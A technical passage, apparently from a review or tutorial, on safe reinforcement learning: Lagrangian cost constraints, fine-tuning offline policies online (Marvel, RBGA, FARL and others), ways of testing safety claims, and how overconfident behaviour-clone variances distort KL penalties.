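With no imitation term, the delivery robot switches abruptly from the short cut to the detour at $\lambda=2/0.3\approx6.67$, so with a cost limit of 0.1, $\lambda$ never settles. It rises by $0.2\eta$ after each round of short cuts and falls by $0.1\eta$ after each round of detours, so in the long run the robot takes short cuts in one round out of three. Its average cost is then 0.1, which meets the limit, but each policy costs either 0.3 or 0, and an engineer who saves the last policy could get either kind.

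A KL penalty helps here because it makes the policy change gradually with the price. With a perfect clone as the reference, the two routes tie at 6.67 and the penalty selects the expert's own one-in-three mixture. The smoothed clone from twenty trips takes the short cut slightly too often, so the price has to be higher. With α = 2, the robot takes the short cut a third of the time when

$$8\,e^{(10-0.3\lambda)/2}=\tfrac12\big(14\,e^{8/2}+1\big)$$

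where 8, 14 and 1 are the clone's relative weights on the short cut, the detour and waiting. The solution is $\lambda\approx7.55$.

| Multiplier λ | Short-cut probability | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 9.21 | 0.182 |
| 6.67 | 0.36 | 8.72 | 0.109 |
| 7.55 | 0.33 | 8.66 | 0.100 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 8.27 | 0.042 |

The starting value of $\lambda$ also matters. Without an imitation term, and with $\lambda$ starting at 0 and $\eta=0.1$, $\lambda$ rises by only 0.02 per update, and the robot takes the short cut on every trip for 334 updates. At twenty trips per update, it has about 2,000 collisions, three times as many as the limit allows.

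### Why a pretrained agent can be too cautious

Online learning from scratch starts with many violations, which is a reason to train a safe policy offline and continue from there. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, found that the simplest version of this works badly. They trained a policy and both critics offline on data with rewards and costs, then loaded them into SAC-Lag. On a simulated task called BallCircle, with a cost limit of 20, the offline policy earned a reward of 166. After 100 online updates, the reward had fallen to 55 and the cost was zero, well below the limit.

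The cost critic is part of the problem. Offline safe RL methods train it to overestimate the cost of actions missing from the data, to keep the policy away from them. Most recorded steps have no cost, so the critic also learns to predict almost none for familiar actions. The agent then keeps choosing familiar actions even when better ones with acceptable costs lie just outside the data.

The multiplier from offline training doesn't help either, because its scale depends on the offline algorithm's objective. On BallCircle, one offline algorithm ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while SAC-Lag needed about 0.65 online. If the delivery robot started at 1,500 with the step size above, it would make about 149,000 updates before taking its first short cut.

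### Marvel: realigning the critics and controlling the price

Chen and colleagues' method, Marvel, corrects the critics before online training begins. The offline policy $\pi_0$ stays fixed while both critics learn its actual consequences from the recorded data, without the added pessimism. Their targets are

$$Q_r(s,a)\leftarrow r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}\big[Q_r(s',a')-\kappa_r\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')\big]$$

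$$Q_c(s,a)\leftarrow c+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}\big[Q_c(s',a')-\kappa_c\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')\big]$$

The small coefficients $\kappa_r$ and $\kappa_c$ raise both estimates where the policy is uncertain. Chen and colleagues recommend a larger coefficient for reward, to encourage exploration, and a smaller one for cost, to keep the cost estimate accurate. They call this step value pre-alignment.

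To check the alignment, they compared the critics' rankings of state-action pairs with returns and costs measured in the simulator, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On recorded BallCircle states, alignment raised the correlation from −0.39 to 0.83 for the reward critic and from 0.17 to 0.83 for the cost critic. From random starting points, the correlations reached only 0.57 and 0.36. On the CarRun task, they were −0.01 and 0.13 from random starting points even after alignment, so the critics' rankings there were little better than chance away from the data.

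Better critics make the agent more adventurous, so the price has to respond quickly. Marvel sets it with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$\lambda_t=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\tilde e_t+I_t+K_D\,D_t\big)$$

Here $\tilde e_t$ is a smoothed average of recent excess cost. The term $I_t$ adds up $K_I$ times the excess from every round and never falls below zero, so on its own it is the ordinary multiplier update. The term $D_t$ measures how much the smoothed cost has risen over a recent window, and is zero if the cost has fallen.

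For the delivery robot with $K_P=20$ and $K_I=0.1$, and ignoring the smoothing, a cost 0.2 over the limit raises the Lagrange multiplier to about 4 at once, while the ordinary update would raise it to 0.02. Marvel also adapts the controller by increasing $K_P$ and $K_I$ while recent cost is over the limit, reducing them when cost is under it, and increasing $K_D$ when cost fluctuates.

Chen and colleagues tested Marvel on ten simulated tasks with five training runs each. The table shows reward followed by cost for six of the tasks, all with a cost limit of 20. "Warm start" means loading the offline policy and critics unchanged. JSRL, which uses the offline policy as a guide, and PEX, which uses it as a source of alternative actions, both had the same PID controller as Marvel.

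| Task | Offline policy | Marvel | Warm start | From scratch | JSRL | PEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166, 11 | 604, 19.8 | 177, 18.5 | 242, 10.9 | 2, 165 | −4, 40 |
| BallRun | 262, 3 | 307, 5.5 | 132, 23 | 315, 5.6 | 174, 92 | −556, 89 |
| CarCircle | 265, 14 | 341, 19.5 | 142, 24 | 115, 12.7 | 1, 130 | −13, 143 |
| CarRun | 544, 72 | 548, 18.2 | 391, 16.9 | 294, 7.2 | 127, 128 | 153, 39 |
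| AntCircle | 4.0, 39 | 5.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0 | 1.5, 0 | 0.6, 1.9 | 6.9, 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 113, 17 | 1545, 20.0 | 974, 15.4 | 1074, 28.8 | 28, 3.8 | −156, 0.2 |

Marvel earned the most reward within the cost limit on four of the six tasks. Its main advantage is speed. After 100 updates on BallCircle, Marvel earned a reward of 580 at a cost of 19.2, while the agent trained from scratch earned 171 at a cost of 89. The agent trained from scratch might well catch up with more training, since a standard implementation uses 1.5 million environment steps on this task and Marvel needed about 120,000.

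Some of the gain also reflects a weak starting point. Chen and colleagues tried a larger offline model, a constrained decision transformer, which earned a reward of 522 on BallCircle at a cost of 18.3 before online training. After fine-tuning on HalfCheetah, it earned 1,537 at a cost of 3.9, almost Marvel's reward at a fifth of the cost. However, it exceeded the cost limit on four of the six tasks after fine-tuning.

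Marvel needs both pre-alignment and the PID controller. With the PID controller alone, the agent learned as slowly as it did with a warm start. With pre-alignment and the ordinary multiplier update, its cost took much longer to fall. Realigning only the cost critic left the BallCircle reward at 64, and training new critics during pre-alignment instead of correcting the old ones gave a reward of 1 at a cost of 51.

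Chen and colleagues also trained a policy by behaviour cloning on the offline data, estimated critics for it and used them to start online training. The agent failed to stay within the cost limit even with the PID controller. They attribute this to unsafe actions that the policy had copied from the data.

### Linking the imitation penalty to safety

With a KL penalty and a multiplier, the engineer has one strength to choose and the algorithm has another to adjust. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, use the same number for both. They first train a guide in a simulator that reports costs but not the reward of the eventual task. The guide earns a bonus for moving around, so it learns to explore widely within the cost limit. A separate policy, the student, then learns the real task from the reward

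$$r(s,a)+\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is also the price the student pays per unit of cost. When the student is unsafe, $\beta$ rises and pulls it towards the guide. When the student is safe, $\beta$ falls and lets it pursue reward.

With the smoothed clone as the delivery robot's guide, $\beta$ would settle at about 10.1. The robot would meet the limit, but the stronger pull would also preserve some of the clone's useless waits. Its expected reward would be 8.50, compared with 8.66 when $\alpha$ is fixed at 2, but the engineer would not have to tune the KL strength.

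The guide also acts as a rescuer. The student starts each episode, and the guide takes over for the rest of it once the student incurs any cost. This can't prevent the first violation, so it suits a cost limit that allows a few violations per episode.

In three simulated navigation tasks, with ten training runs each, the robot stayed within its limit throughout training. When only the student collected data, it broke the limit early on but eventually became safe. Training was safe when only the guide collected data, but the student didn't learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task. Using a KL weight that was fixed or declined on a schedule was equally safe, but the student learned more slowly. Starting from a policy pretrained on the guide's task didn't improve safety and sometimes made things worse.

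These results depend on the guide's actions having the same cost in the real task as in the simulator. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the simulator is then also safe in the real task, provided the cost limit used in its training is no higher than the real one. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, for example, the guide may be unsafe too.

### Distilling a large offline policy

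Recordings of human behaviour are often plentiful but contain almost no accidents. *Guided Online Distillation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem in real traffic data recorded by Waymo. Its method, GOLD, first trains a decision transformer, a large sequence model that predicts the next action from recent history and the reward still to be earned. The frozen transformer then guides a small network in a driving simulator, gradually handing over control as in JSRL. This exposes the small network to the dangerous situations that the recordings lack. In navigation tests, the small network ran about ten times as fast as the transformer.

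They trained on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes and tested on 1,000. CVPO in the table is a constrained RL algorithm that learned from scratch.

| Method | Reached the destination | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning, offline | 53% | 1.14 |
| Decision transformer, offline | 54% | 1.25 |
| CVPO | 58% | 1.05 |
| GOLD guided by a clone | 63% | 1.03 |
| GOLD guided by the transformer | 73% | 1.15 |

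Better guidance clearly helped the car reach its destination but did little for safety, since average costs were similar across methods and varied by about 2 within each. On the simulated navigation tasks, the benefit was split more evenly between reward and safety. When a simulated car had to press buttons, GOLD earned a reward of 42.0 at a cost of 6.5, compared with 27.1 at a cost of 8.8 for CVPO, although GOLD had about 100,000 expert trajectories to learn from.

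GOLD subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. This weight doesn't adjust if the car exceeds its cost limit, so the engineer has to find a suitable value by trial. For the delivery robot, a weight of 7.55 would work with α = 2 and this clone, but another clone would need a different weight.

### Predicting failures and recovering

A multiplier reacts to violations after they happen, which is too late if each one breaks something. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, try to intervene beforehand. Their system, FARL, starts with three components trained offline: a task policy, a recovery policy that moves away from trouble, and a model that predicts the next few steps. Before each action, the model simulates the task policy's next $H$ steps and adds up the discounted probability of failure:

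$$C_H=\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\,P(\text{failure at step }i)$$

If the total exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy chooses the action instead of the task policy. Online training changes only the task policy, because failures are too rare to retrain the other components reliably.

FARL needs recordings of failures and recoveries as well as successes. In simulation, the researchers used 20 task demonstrations, 120 recoveries and between 20,000 and 200,000 steps from failing runs. In the real-world experiments, an operator deliberately steered a robot arm into typical failures. Recording all three kinds of demonstration took 30 to 60 minutes per task, so causing failures on purpose is practical when a ball rolls out of bounds, but less practical when the failure is a crash.

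Over a million steps of simulated practice on each of four tasks, FARL failed in 43.6% fewer episodes on average than the same learning algorithm without recovery. It still failed in between 879 and 3,393 episodes, depending on the task. On the real arm, which practised for 50 episodes on each of three tasks, failures fell by 73.1%.

Looking ahead helped most when objects moved unpredictably. Replacing the predictive model with an ordinary safety critic nearly doubled the failures in a simulated ball-kicking task, from 879 to 1,687. Three standard constrained RL algorithms that started from the same pretrained policy earned far less reward than FARL. On one pushing task they scored between 95 and 421, against FARL's 4,594. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that such algorithms need adapting to make good use of a pretrained policy.

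The paper also proves that recovery improves learning, assuming that safe actions bring more reward than risky ones. That assumption is reasonable when hitting a vase ruins the task, but it is false for the delivery robot, whose risky route earns the most reward. The recovery policy would have to reduce that robot's reward.

*Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL* (Cai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) separates seeking reward from staying safe more completely. One learner seeks reward freely, while a guardian changes its proposed actions so that every executed action complies with the safety rules. This guarantee can cover only the hazards that the rules describe.

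### Tracking the remaining budget

If an episode has a cost limit of 30, an action that risks 5 more is acceptable at the start but not after the agent has already incurred 28. An ordinary multiplier has the same value in both situations. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, make the choice of action depend on how much of the limit is left. RBGA stands for residual-budget guide arbitration, and the budget before step $t$ is

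$$b_t=d-\sum_{j=0}^{t-1}\gamma^{j}c_j$$

In RBGA, as in JSRL, a frozen offline guide assists a learner during the first part of each episode. At each of these steps, both policies propose an action. For each action, a cost critic estimates the remaining cost of the episode if the agent takes that action and then follows the learner. RBGA executes the guide's action if its estimated cost fits the budget and exceeds the learner's by no more than a margin $\zeta$. Otherwise, it executes the learner's action if that fits the budget. If neither action fits, it executes the one with the lower estimated cost.

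The invented episode below uses the settings from the experiments: a limit of 30, a margin of 1 and no discounting. The guide is available for the first 55 of 75 steps.

| Step | Cost so far | Budget left | Guide's estimate | Learner's estimate | Who acts, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 22 | 21.5 | Guide: fits the budget, within the margin |
| 20 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 13 | Learner: guide is 3 more expensive |
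| 40 | 21 | 9 | 8 | 10 | Guide: only its action fits |
| 50 | 26 | 4 | 7 | 6 | Learner: neither fits, learner is cheaper |
| 60 | 31 | −1 | – | 2 | Learner: guide no longer available |

The episode ends over its cost limit even though RBGA followed its rule throughout. The rule can only choose between two proposals, and at step 50 the cost of both was too high. After step 55, the rule no longer depends on the budget.

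Yu and colleagues prove two bounds, both of which assume that the critic's estimates are within $\varepsilon_C$ of the true expected costs. If the chosen action's estimate fits the budget, the cost so far plus the expected remaining cost is at most $d+\varepsilon_C$, provided the learner acts from then on. The second bound covers whole episodes. Let $E$ be the amount by which a policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, or zero if it stays within it, and let $G$ be the largest number of steps for which the guide may currently be available. Without discounting, the bound is

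$$E_{\text{combined}}\le E_{\text{learner}}+\frac{G}{2}\,(\zeta+2\varepsilon_C)$$

At the start of training $G$ is 75, so even with a perfect critic and a learner that meets the limit, the bound allows an average excess of 37.5, which is more than the limit itself. The bound tightens as training shortens the guide's period. Once the guide is gone, the bound guarantees only that the combined policy is as safe as the learner. The bound also applies only to expected cost, so it would hold even if a few episodes were far over the limit.

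The critic has to learn before its estimates are useful. RBGA collects 500,000 steps before training starts and then makes 2,000 updates before it applies the budget rule. During this period the guide assists, but the budget isn't checked. With the paper's settings, the simulated hands take about 1.3 million steps in that time, or more than 17,000 full-length episodes.

Yu and colleagues tested RBGA on four simulated tasks in which two robot hands pass or throw an object, and bending certain finger joints too far incurs a cost. Over three training runs per task, RBGA kept the average cost close to 30 and earned more reward than SAC-Lag trained from scratch, direct fine-tuning, and versions of JSRL and PEX with multipliers. Without the budget rule, the agent took longer to meet the limit and earned no more reward. They also ran a policy trained entirely in simulation on a real arm and hand,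 which grasped a cube.

### Four meanings of "safe"

A paper that calls its agent safe may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Runs to use | Figure to report |
|---|---|---|
| Low average cost | Many episodes with a fixed policy | Mean cost, with a confidence interval |
| No violation in any episode | Many episodes, including difficult starts | Number of episodes with a violation, and the worst one |
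| Safety during training | Every episode from the first online step | Total cost, and the share of episodes over the limit |
| Safety after training | New episodes with the final policy, without temporary helpers | Both of the first two figures |

The Lagrangian method is meant to keep average cost low, and testing whether it does takes many episodes. If the delivery robot has 10 collisions in 100 trips, its true collision rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. With 100 collisions in 1,000 trips, the range narrows to about 8% to 12%. The test should use the policy in the form the engineer will deploy, because switching from sampling actions to always taking the most probable one can change the cost.

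Even when the robot meets its average limit of 0.1, it has only a 35% chance of completing ten trips without a collision. Marvel reports an average cost of 20.0 against a limit of 20, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit unless all had the same cost.

To rule out violations altogether, the agent has to avoid states from which it can no longer escape. A car travelling at full speed two metres from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but no policy can save it. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, use a function that identifies such states:

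$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\,\max_{t\ge0}\,h(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

Here $h$ is positive when the agent violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. If $V_h^*(s)$ is positive, every policy starting from $s$ leads to a violation. The method trains the policy to pursue reward in states it estimates to be safe and to reduce violations in the rest. It estimates $V_h^*$ from recordings, so the estimate can be wrong for states that the recordings cover poorly.

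Testing can't prove that violations never occur. After 300 episodes without a violation, an engineer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

Safety during training concerns every policy that collects data, including any guide or recovery policy. The total cost has to include warm-up periods and runs made only to train a critic. Chen and colleagues plot the best reward achieved against the total cost incurred by then. Marvel beat its rivals on that measure, but its cost often spiked at the start. In one CarRun experiment, its cost was still 60 after 100 updates, three times the limit, before it fell to 19.2.

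Yang and colleagues measured safety during training and also tested the safety of the student alone in 100 episodes after each training epoch. EGPO, a rival method in which an expert intervenes when necessary, was safe throughout training, but the policy it produced was unsafe without the expert. If the deployed robot will keep the guide or recovery policy, the engineer should test the whole system, including what happens when that policy is slow or fails.

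## When the clone is overconfident away from the demonstrations

A KL penalty can be well tuned in the states the expert visited and far too strong everywhere else. For continuous actions, its strength depends on the clone's variance as well as on the coefficient α, and the demonstrations constrain that variance only in the states they contain. Rudner and colleagues found that a Gaussian clone trained by maximum likelihood can have almost no variance in unfamiliar states. The penalty then pulls the agent towards an action that is little better than a guess, and does so more strongly than it pulls the agent towards the expert's actions in the demonstrated states.

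### How a small variance strengthens the pull

Suppose an action is a single number. The agent's policy is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the clone's has mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

The clone's variance is in the denominator, so the penalty for a given gap between the means grows without limit as $\sigma_0^2$ shrinks. For example, suppose a car has drifted onto the verge, where the agent's steering angle has mean 0 and variance 0.01, and the clone's has mean 0.5. The divergence is 12.5 if the clone's variance is also 0.01, and about 128 if it is 0.001.

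Training follows the gradient of this penalty. For an action $a$ sampled from the agent's policy, Rudner and colleagues show that the clone contributes the term

$$\alpha\,\frac{a-\mu_0(s)}{\sigma_0^2(s)}$$

With α = 1 and a gap of 0.5, cutting the variance from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the pull from 50 to 500.

The critic pulls the agent away from the clone's guess if it assigns a higher value to the agent's own steering. If the value rises by 20 for each unit of angle away from the guess, the agent settles $20\sigma_0^2/\alpha$ from it, which is 0.2 with the larger variance and 0.02 with the smaller one. The effective strength of the penalty is therefore $\alpha/\sigma_0^2$. If an engineer chose $\alpha$ by watching the agent in familiar states, the penalty is ten times stronger wherever the variance is ten times lower than in those states.

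Large gradients can also make training unstable. Suppose the agent's mean follows plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.003. If the clone's variance is 0.01, the penalty alone shrinks the gap between the two means to 70% of its size at each step. If the variance is 0.001, each step overshoots the clone's mean and doubles the gap. The critic is also affected, because its estimate of the return includes future penalties. Rudner and colleagues found that the gradients of its loss explode in the same way.

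### Why the variance collapses

A clone's variance should reflect both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in the expert's own actions, which more recordings would not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, because many functions fit the demonstrations equally well but disagree elsewhere. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that a confidence score from a single model cannot represent epistemic uncertainty, since the model is only one of those functions.

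Maximum likelihood captures only aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the recorded actions. As the network predicts those actions better, a smaller variance gives a higher likelihood, so the variance shrinks, even where there are no data. Rudner and colleagues found that the variance away from the demonstrations kept falling during training. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the variance away from the demonstrations ended close to zero, lower than on the demonstrations.

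The clone's mean action can also be wrong. Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, observe that clones which squash their actions into a fixed range typically drift to the ends of that range in unfamiliar states. If such a clone were driving a car and strayed onto the verge, it would confidently turn the wheel to full lock.

### Testing small variances directly

Rudner and colleagues first changed only the reference policy's variance, using walking and running robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They gave the policy a mean that reached 60% of the best possible performance and set its variance to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001 in every state. As the variance fell, the divergence and the gradients grew sharply, training became unstable, and returns collapsed or improved less. Even smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

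This confirms that a tiny variance can ruin training, but it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar states because the variance was the same in every state. Dividing a constant variance by ten strengthens the pull on the agent's mean as much as multiplying α by ten would, and a very strong penalty towards a 60% policy would limit an agent even without overconfidence in unfamiliar states.

### A reference policy that widens away from the data

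The remedy that Rudner and colleagues propose is to replace the neural-network clone with a Gaussian process (GP). A GP predicts the action in a new state by comparing that state with every recorded one. A function $k(s,s')$, the kernel, measures how similar two states are, and the variance is

$$\sigma_0^2(s)=k(s,s)-k(s,S)\,\big[K+\sigma_n^2 I\big]^{-1}k(S,s)$$

Here $S$ is the set of recorded states, $K$ is the matrix of similarities between them, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the noise in the expert's actions. The first term is the variance before seeing any data, and the second is how much the recordings reduce it. As a state gets farther from the recorded ones, its similarity to them approaches zero, and so does the reduction.

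The table shows this for a single recorded state, with a starting variance of 1, noise of 0.01 and a similarity of $e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$ at distance $d$. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.

| Distance | GP variance | Pull for a gap of 0.5, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 50 |
| ℓ/2 | 0.23 | 2.2 |
| ℓ | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 2ℓ | 0.98 | 0.5 |

A network with a collapsed variance of 0.001 would pull with a force of 500 at any of these distances. With the GP, the agent stays close to the expert in states near the demonstrations and mostly follows the critic elsewhere. This depends on a sensible length scale, since one that is too long makes the GP overconfident in distant states. On a hazardous task, the weaker pull away from the demonstrations also leaves the agent free to take dangerous actions.

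Rudner and colleagues tested the GP reference with six training runs per experiment. On three MuJoCo tasks, with 15 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, it outperformed every method they compared it with, including AWAC, which doesn't use an explicit reference policy. The closest comparison was BRAC, which used the same actor-critic algorithm with a neural-network clone, learned more slowly and reached a lower final return.

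Each simulated-hand task came with 25 demonstrations of 200 steps and gave a reward only for success. With the GP reference, the hand reached a stable 90% success rate at opening the door within 100,000 interactions. AWAC needed four times as many interactions and was much less stable, and most of the other methods learned nothing useful. On the pen-turning task, the GP reference did at least as well as the alternatives.

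On HalfCheetah, a single demonstration worked as well as all 15. Using fewer demonstrations saves time, because the computation needed to evaluate a GP grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. With 1,000 steps, a training epoch of 1,000 batches took 16.1 seconds, against 12.0 with a neural-network reference. With 15,000 steps it took 46.5 seconds, almost four times as long as with the network. Rudner and colleagues call the increase modest, which is accurate for the smaller dataset but not for the larger one. An engineer with many recordings could first try fitting the GP to a fraction of them.

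### Why simpler repairs fell short

Setting a minimum variance for the clone limits how strongly the policy is pulled towards it, but doesn't make that pull weaker in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones. The maximum-likelihood and ensemble references in the study already had a minimum of about 0.01.

The door task provides the best evidence that the shape of the variance matters. Rudner and colleagues gave every reference policy the same mean, taken from the GP, and changed only the variance, so a bad mean cannot explain the differences in results. Following that mean alone opened the door on about 80% of attempts. With neural-network variances, the trained agents reached success rates of at most 20% and eventually got worse. With the GP's variance, they reached nearly 100%.

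Training the clone with an entropy bonus raised its variance, but the variance remained higher near the demonstrations than away from them, apart from scattered regions of high variance. Penalising large network weights did not help either, and a strong penalty stopped the network from fitting the variation in the demonstrations.

A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so its pull depends on the standard deviation instead of the variance. Cutting the variance tenfold therefore strengthens the pull only about threefold. But agents with a Laplace reference still learned nothing useful on the two hand tasks.

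Ensembles come closer to measuring epistemic uncertainty, because they combine several networks and count the disagreement between them as extra variance. But networks trained on the same demonstrations can extrapolate in the same way, and the variance still collapsed in some regions. On HalfCheetah with 15 demonstrations, ensembles were competitive with the GP, as were networks that estimate uncertainty by randomly switching off some of their units. They fell further behind the GP when only one demonstration was available.

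### Images and larger models

A GP that compares states feature by feature suits joint angles and positions but not raw images, where a small camera shift changes almost every pixel. Rudner and colleagues left image inputs to future work, and also did not test discrete actions or large pretrained models.

Watson and colleagues build an approximate GP into a neural network. The network ends in a wide layer of periodic functions, which makes the clone return to a preset, spread-out distribution outside the data. Their method, coherent soft imitation learning, also derives a reward from the clone:

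$$\tilde r(s,a)=\alpha\big(\log\pi_0(a\mid s)-\log p(a\mid s)\big)$$

where $p$ is a uniform policy. In familiar states, the reward is positive for the expert's actions and negative for others. In unfamiliar states it should be near zero. If an ordinary Gaussian clone had a variance of 0.001 on the verge and actions ranged from −1 to 1, its own guess would earn a reward of about 3.2 at α = 1, so overconfidence would corrupt the reward as well as the penalty. The periodic layer is only an approximation, and Watson and colleagues found that it can help to correct spurious rewards during training.

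*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* applies this method to pi-0.5, a large pretrained robot model. It freezes pi-0.5 and trains a small image-based clone with a periodic layer, which serves as the reference in place of the large model. It averages the two models' actions and applies the KL penalty only to the small policy. On six simulated tasks, this was the only method tested that never fell below the large model's performance at the start of training. Success at threading rose from 14% to 92%, but there was no significant progress on a long nut-assembly task.

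These results show that a KL penalty can work with images and a large model, but they don't show how much the well-behaved variance contributed. The main RL baseline started from the same kind of clone and differed only in its reward and KL penalty. There is no comparison with the same system using an ordinary Gaussian clone.

### Diffusion and flow policies

Diffusion policies can be overconfident too. In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, then showed it pictures of a cat and a dog. It still produced a movement almost identical to one in the training data. Used as a reference policy, it would pull the agent towards an irrelevant recorded movement, although the study did not test this.

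The probability of a diffusion policy's final action is hard to compute, so a KL penalty needs a different form. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds up the divergences over the denoising steps and proves that the best policy is the same as with a penalty on the final action. This makes the penalty practical to compute, but it still pulls the policy towards whatever the reference does in unfamiliar states.

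*Overcoming Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning via Gaussian Process Diffusion Policy* (Horprasert, Apriaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses a GP to steer a diffusion policy towards actions with high estimated value. The strength of the steering is inversely proportional to the GP's variance, just as the KL pull is inversely proportional to the clone's variance. Because the GP's variance grows away from its data, the steering weakens as the policy moves away from that data. On a simulated walker under changed conditions, the method scored 68% to 123% higher than the methods it was compared with, but it learned entirely offline and on one robot. Horprasert and colleagues also warn that the underlying diffusion policy stays unreliable in states it never saw in training.

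Many recent robot models use flow matching, which turns random noise into an action in $T$ small steps by following a learned velocity. Suppose that uncertainty about the network's weights gives the velocity a random error with variance $v$. The same weights act at every step, so the errors accumulate and the final action has variance $v$. An estimator that treats each step's error as independent gets

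$$T\times\frac{v}{T^2}=\frac{v}{T}$$

which is a hundred times too small with 100 steps. Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Moment Propagation*, prove that an existing estimator called BayesDiff has this flaw: its estimate shrinks towards zero as the number of steps grows. They correct it by tracking how the partly formed action depends on the weights. In a two-dimensional test with 100 steps, BayesDiff gave 1/46 of the true variance and the corrected version came within 1%. They used the new estimates to detect failures and to select demonstrations for fine-tuning, so their value for a KL penalty is still untested.

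### Changing the penalty instead of the clone

An engineer can also keep the clone and relax the penalty where its guidance is poor. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) train real robot arms while a person steps in to correct them. Their method, SiLRI, limits the distance between the agent's action and the person's average action to $\kappa\,\sigma(s)$, where $\sigma(s)$ measures how inconsistent the person is in state $s$ and $\kappa$ is a constant. A separate Lagrange multiplier for each state enforces the limit. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time a leading rival method needed.

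However, $\sigma(s)$ comes from a Gaussian network fitted to the corrections. If $\sigma(s)$ shrinks towards zero in states where nobody has stepped in, the limit becomes tightest where the robot has no guidance. Continued corrections reduce this risk by adding data from the states the robot visits.

For discrete actions, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, weight the penalty by how certain the reference is. If $H(s)$ is the entropy of the reference in state $s$ and $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy, the weight is

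$$\left(\frac{H_{\max}-H(s)}{H_{\max}}\right)^{\beta}$$

Vassoyan and colleagues trained a small language model, GPT-2, to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used RL to extend it to eight. The weighted penalty clearly beat the standard one because the original model was unusually uncertain at the few steps where it had to change. They acknowledge that the weighting does not address overconfidence, since the full penalty still applies where the reference is certain and wrong. Overconfidence does less damage here than with a Gaussian, though. If the reference's probability for an action falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the penalty for taking it rises only from about 4.6 to 6.9.

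Another option is to measure uncertainty in the critic. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) uses an ensemble of critics to estimate the probability that the demonstrated action is better than the agent's, and weights a squared-error imitation term by that probability. If the average estimates are 8 for the demonstrated action and 7 for the agent's, each with a standard deviation of 1, the weight is 0.76. If the standard deviations are 0.1, it is almost 1. On a block-stacking task, the method achieved a 92% success rate, compared with 6.4% for an existing method. The imitation term applies only in recorded states, so it never pulls the agent towards a guess about an unfamiliar one. Like proximal action replacement, the method is risky with a safety-constrained expert.

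Some engineers drop the penalty. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that a diffusion policy for robot navigation improved more without it, probably because the pretraining data contained too few examples of some obstacle layouts. Training still limited the size of each policy update and kept some of the network's layers frozen.

### Plotting the variance against distance

An engineer can check for variance collapse before online training begins, using states at a range of distances from the demonstrations. Nearby states can come from held-out demonstrations. To reach states farther away, the engineer can run the clone with noise added to its actions, in a simulator if the task is hazardous.

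A simple way to measure how far a state is from the demonstrations is to rescale every feature to the same spread and take the distance to the nearest recorded state. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) uses nearest-state distance to decide when a second policy may correct a pretrained one. For images, the distance should be between the features that an encoder extracts, as in the warning system that He and colleagues built for unfamiliar images. Some encoders map unfamiliar images close to familiar ones, and measuring the distance for a few irrelevant images can help detect this.

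The engineer then plots three quantities against distance, on a logarithmic scale:

- the clone's variance $\sigma_0^2(s)$, taking the smallest if the action has several dimensions
- the size of the penalty's gradient, $\alpha\,|a-\mu_0(s)|/\sigma_0^2(s)$, for actions sampled from the agent
- the size of the critic's gradient with respect to the action.

For a diffusion or flow policy, the spread of a few dozen sampled actions can stand in for the variance.

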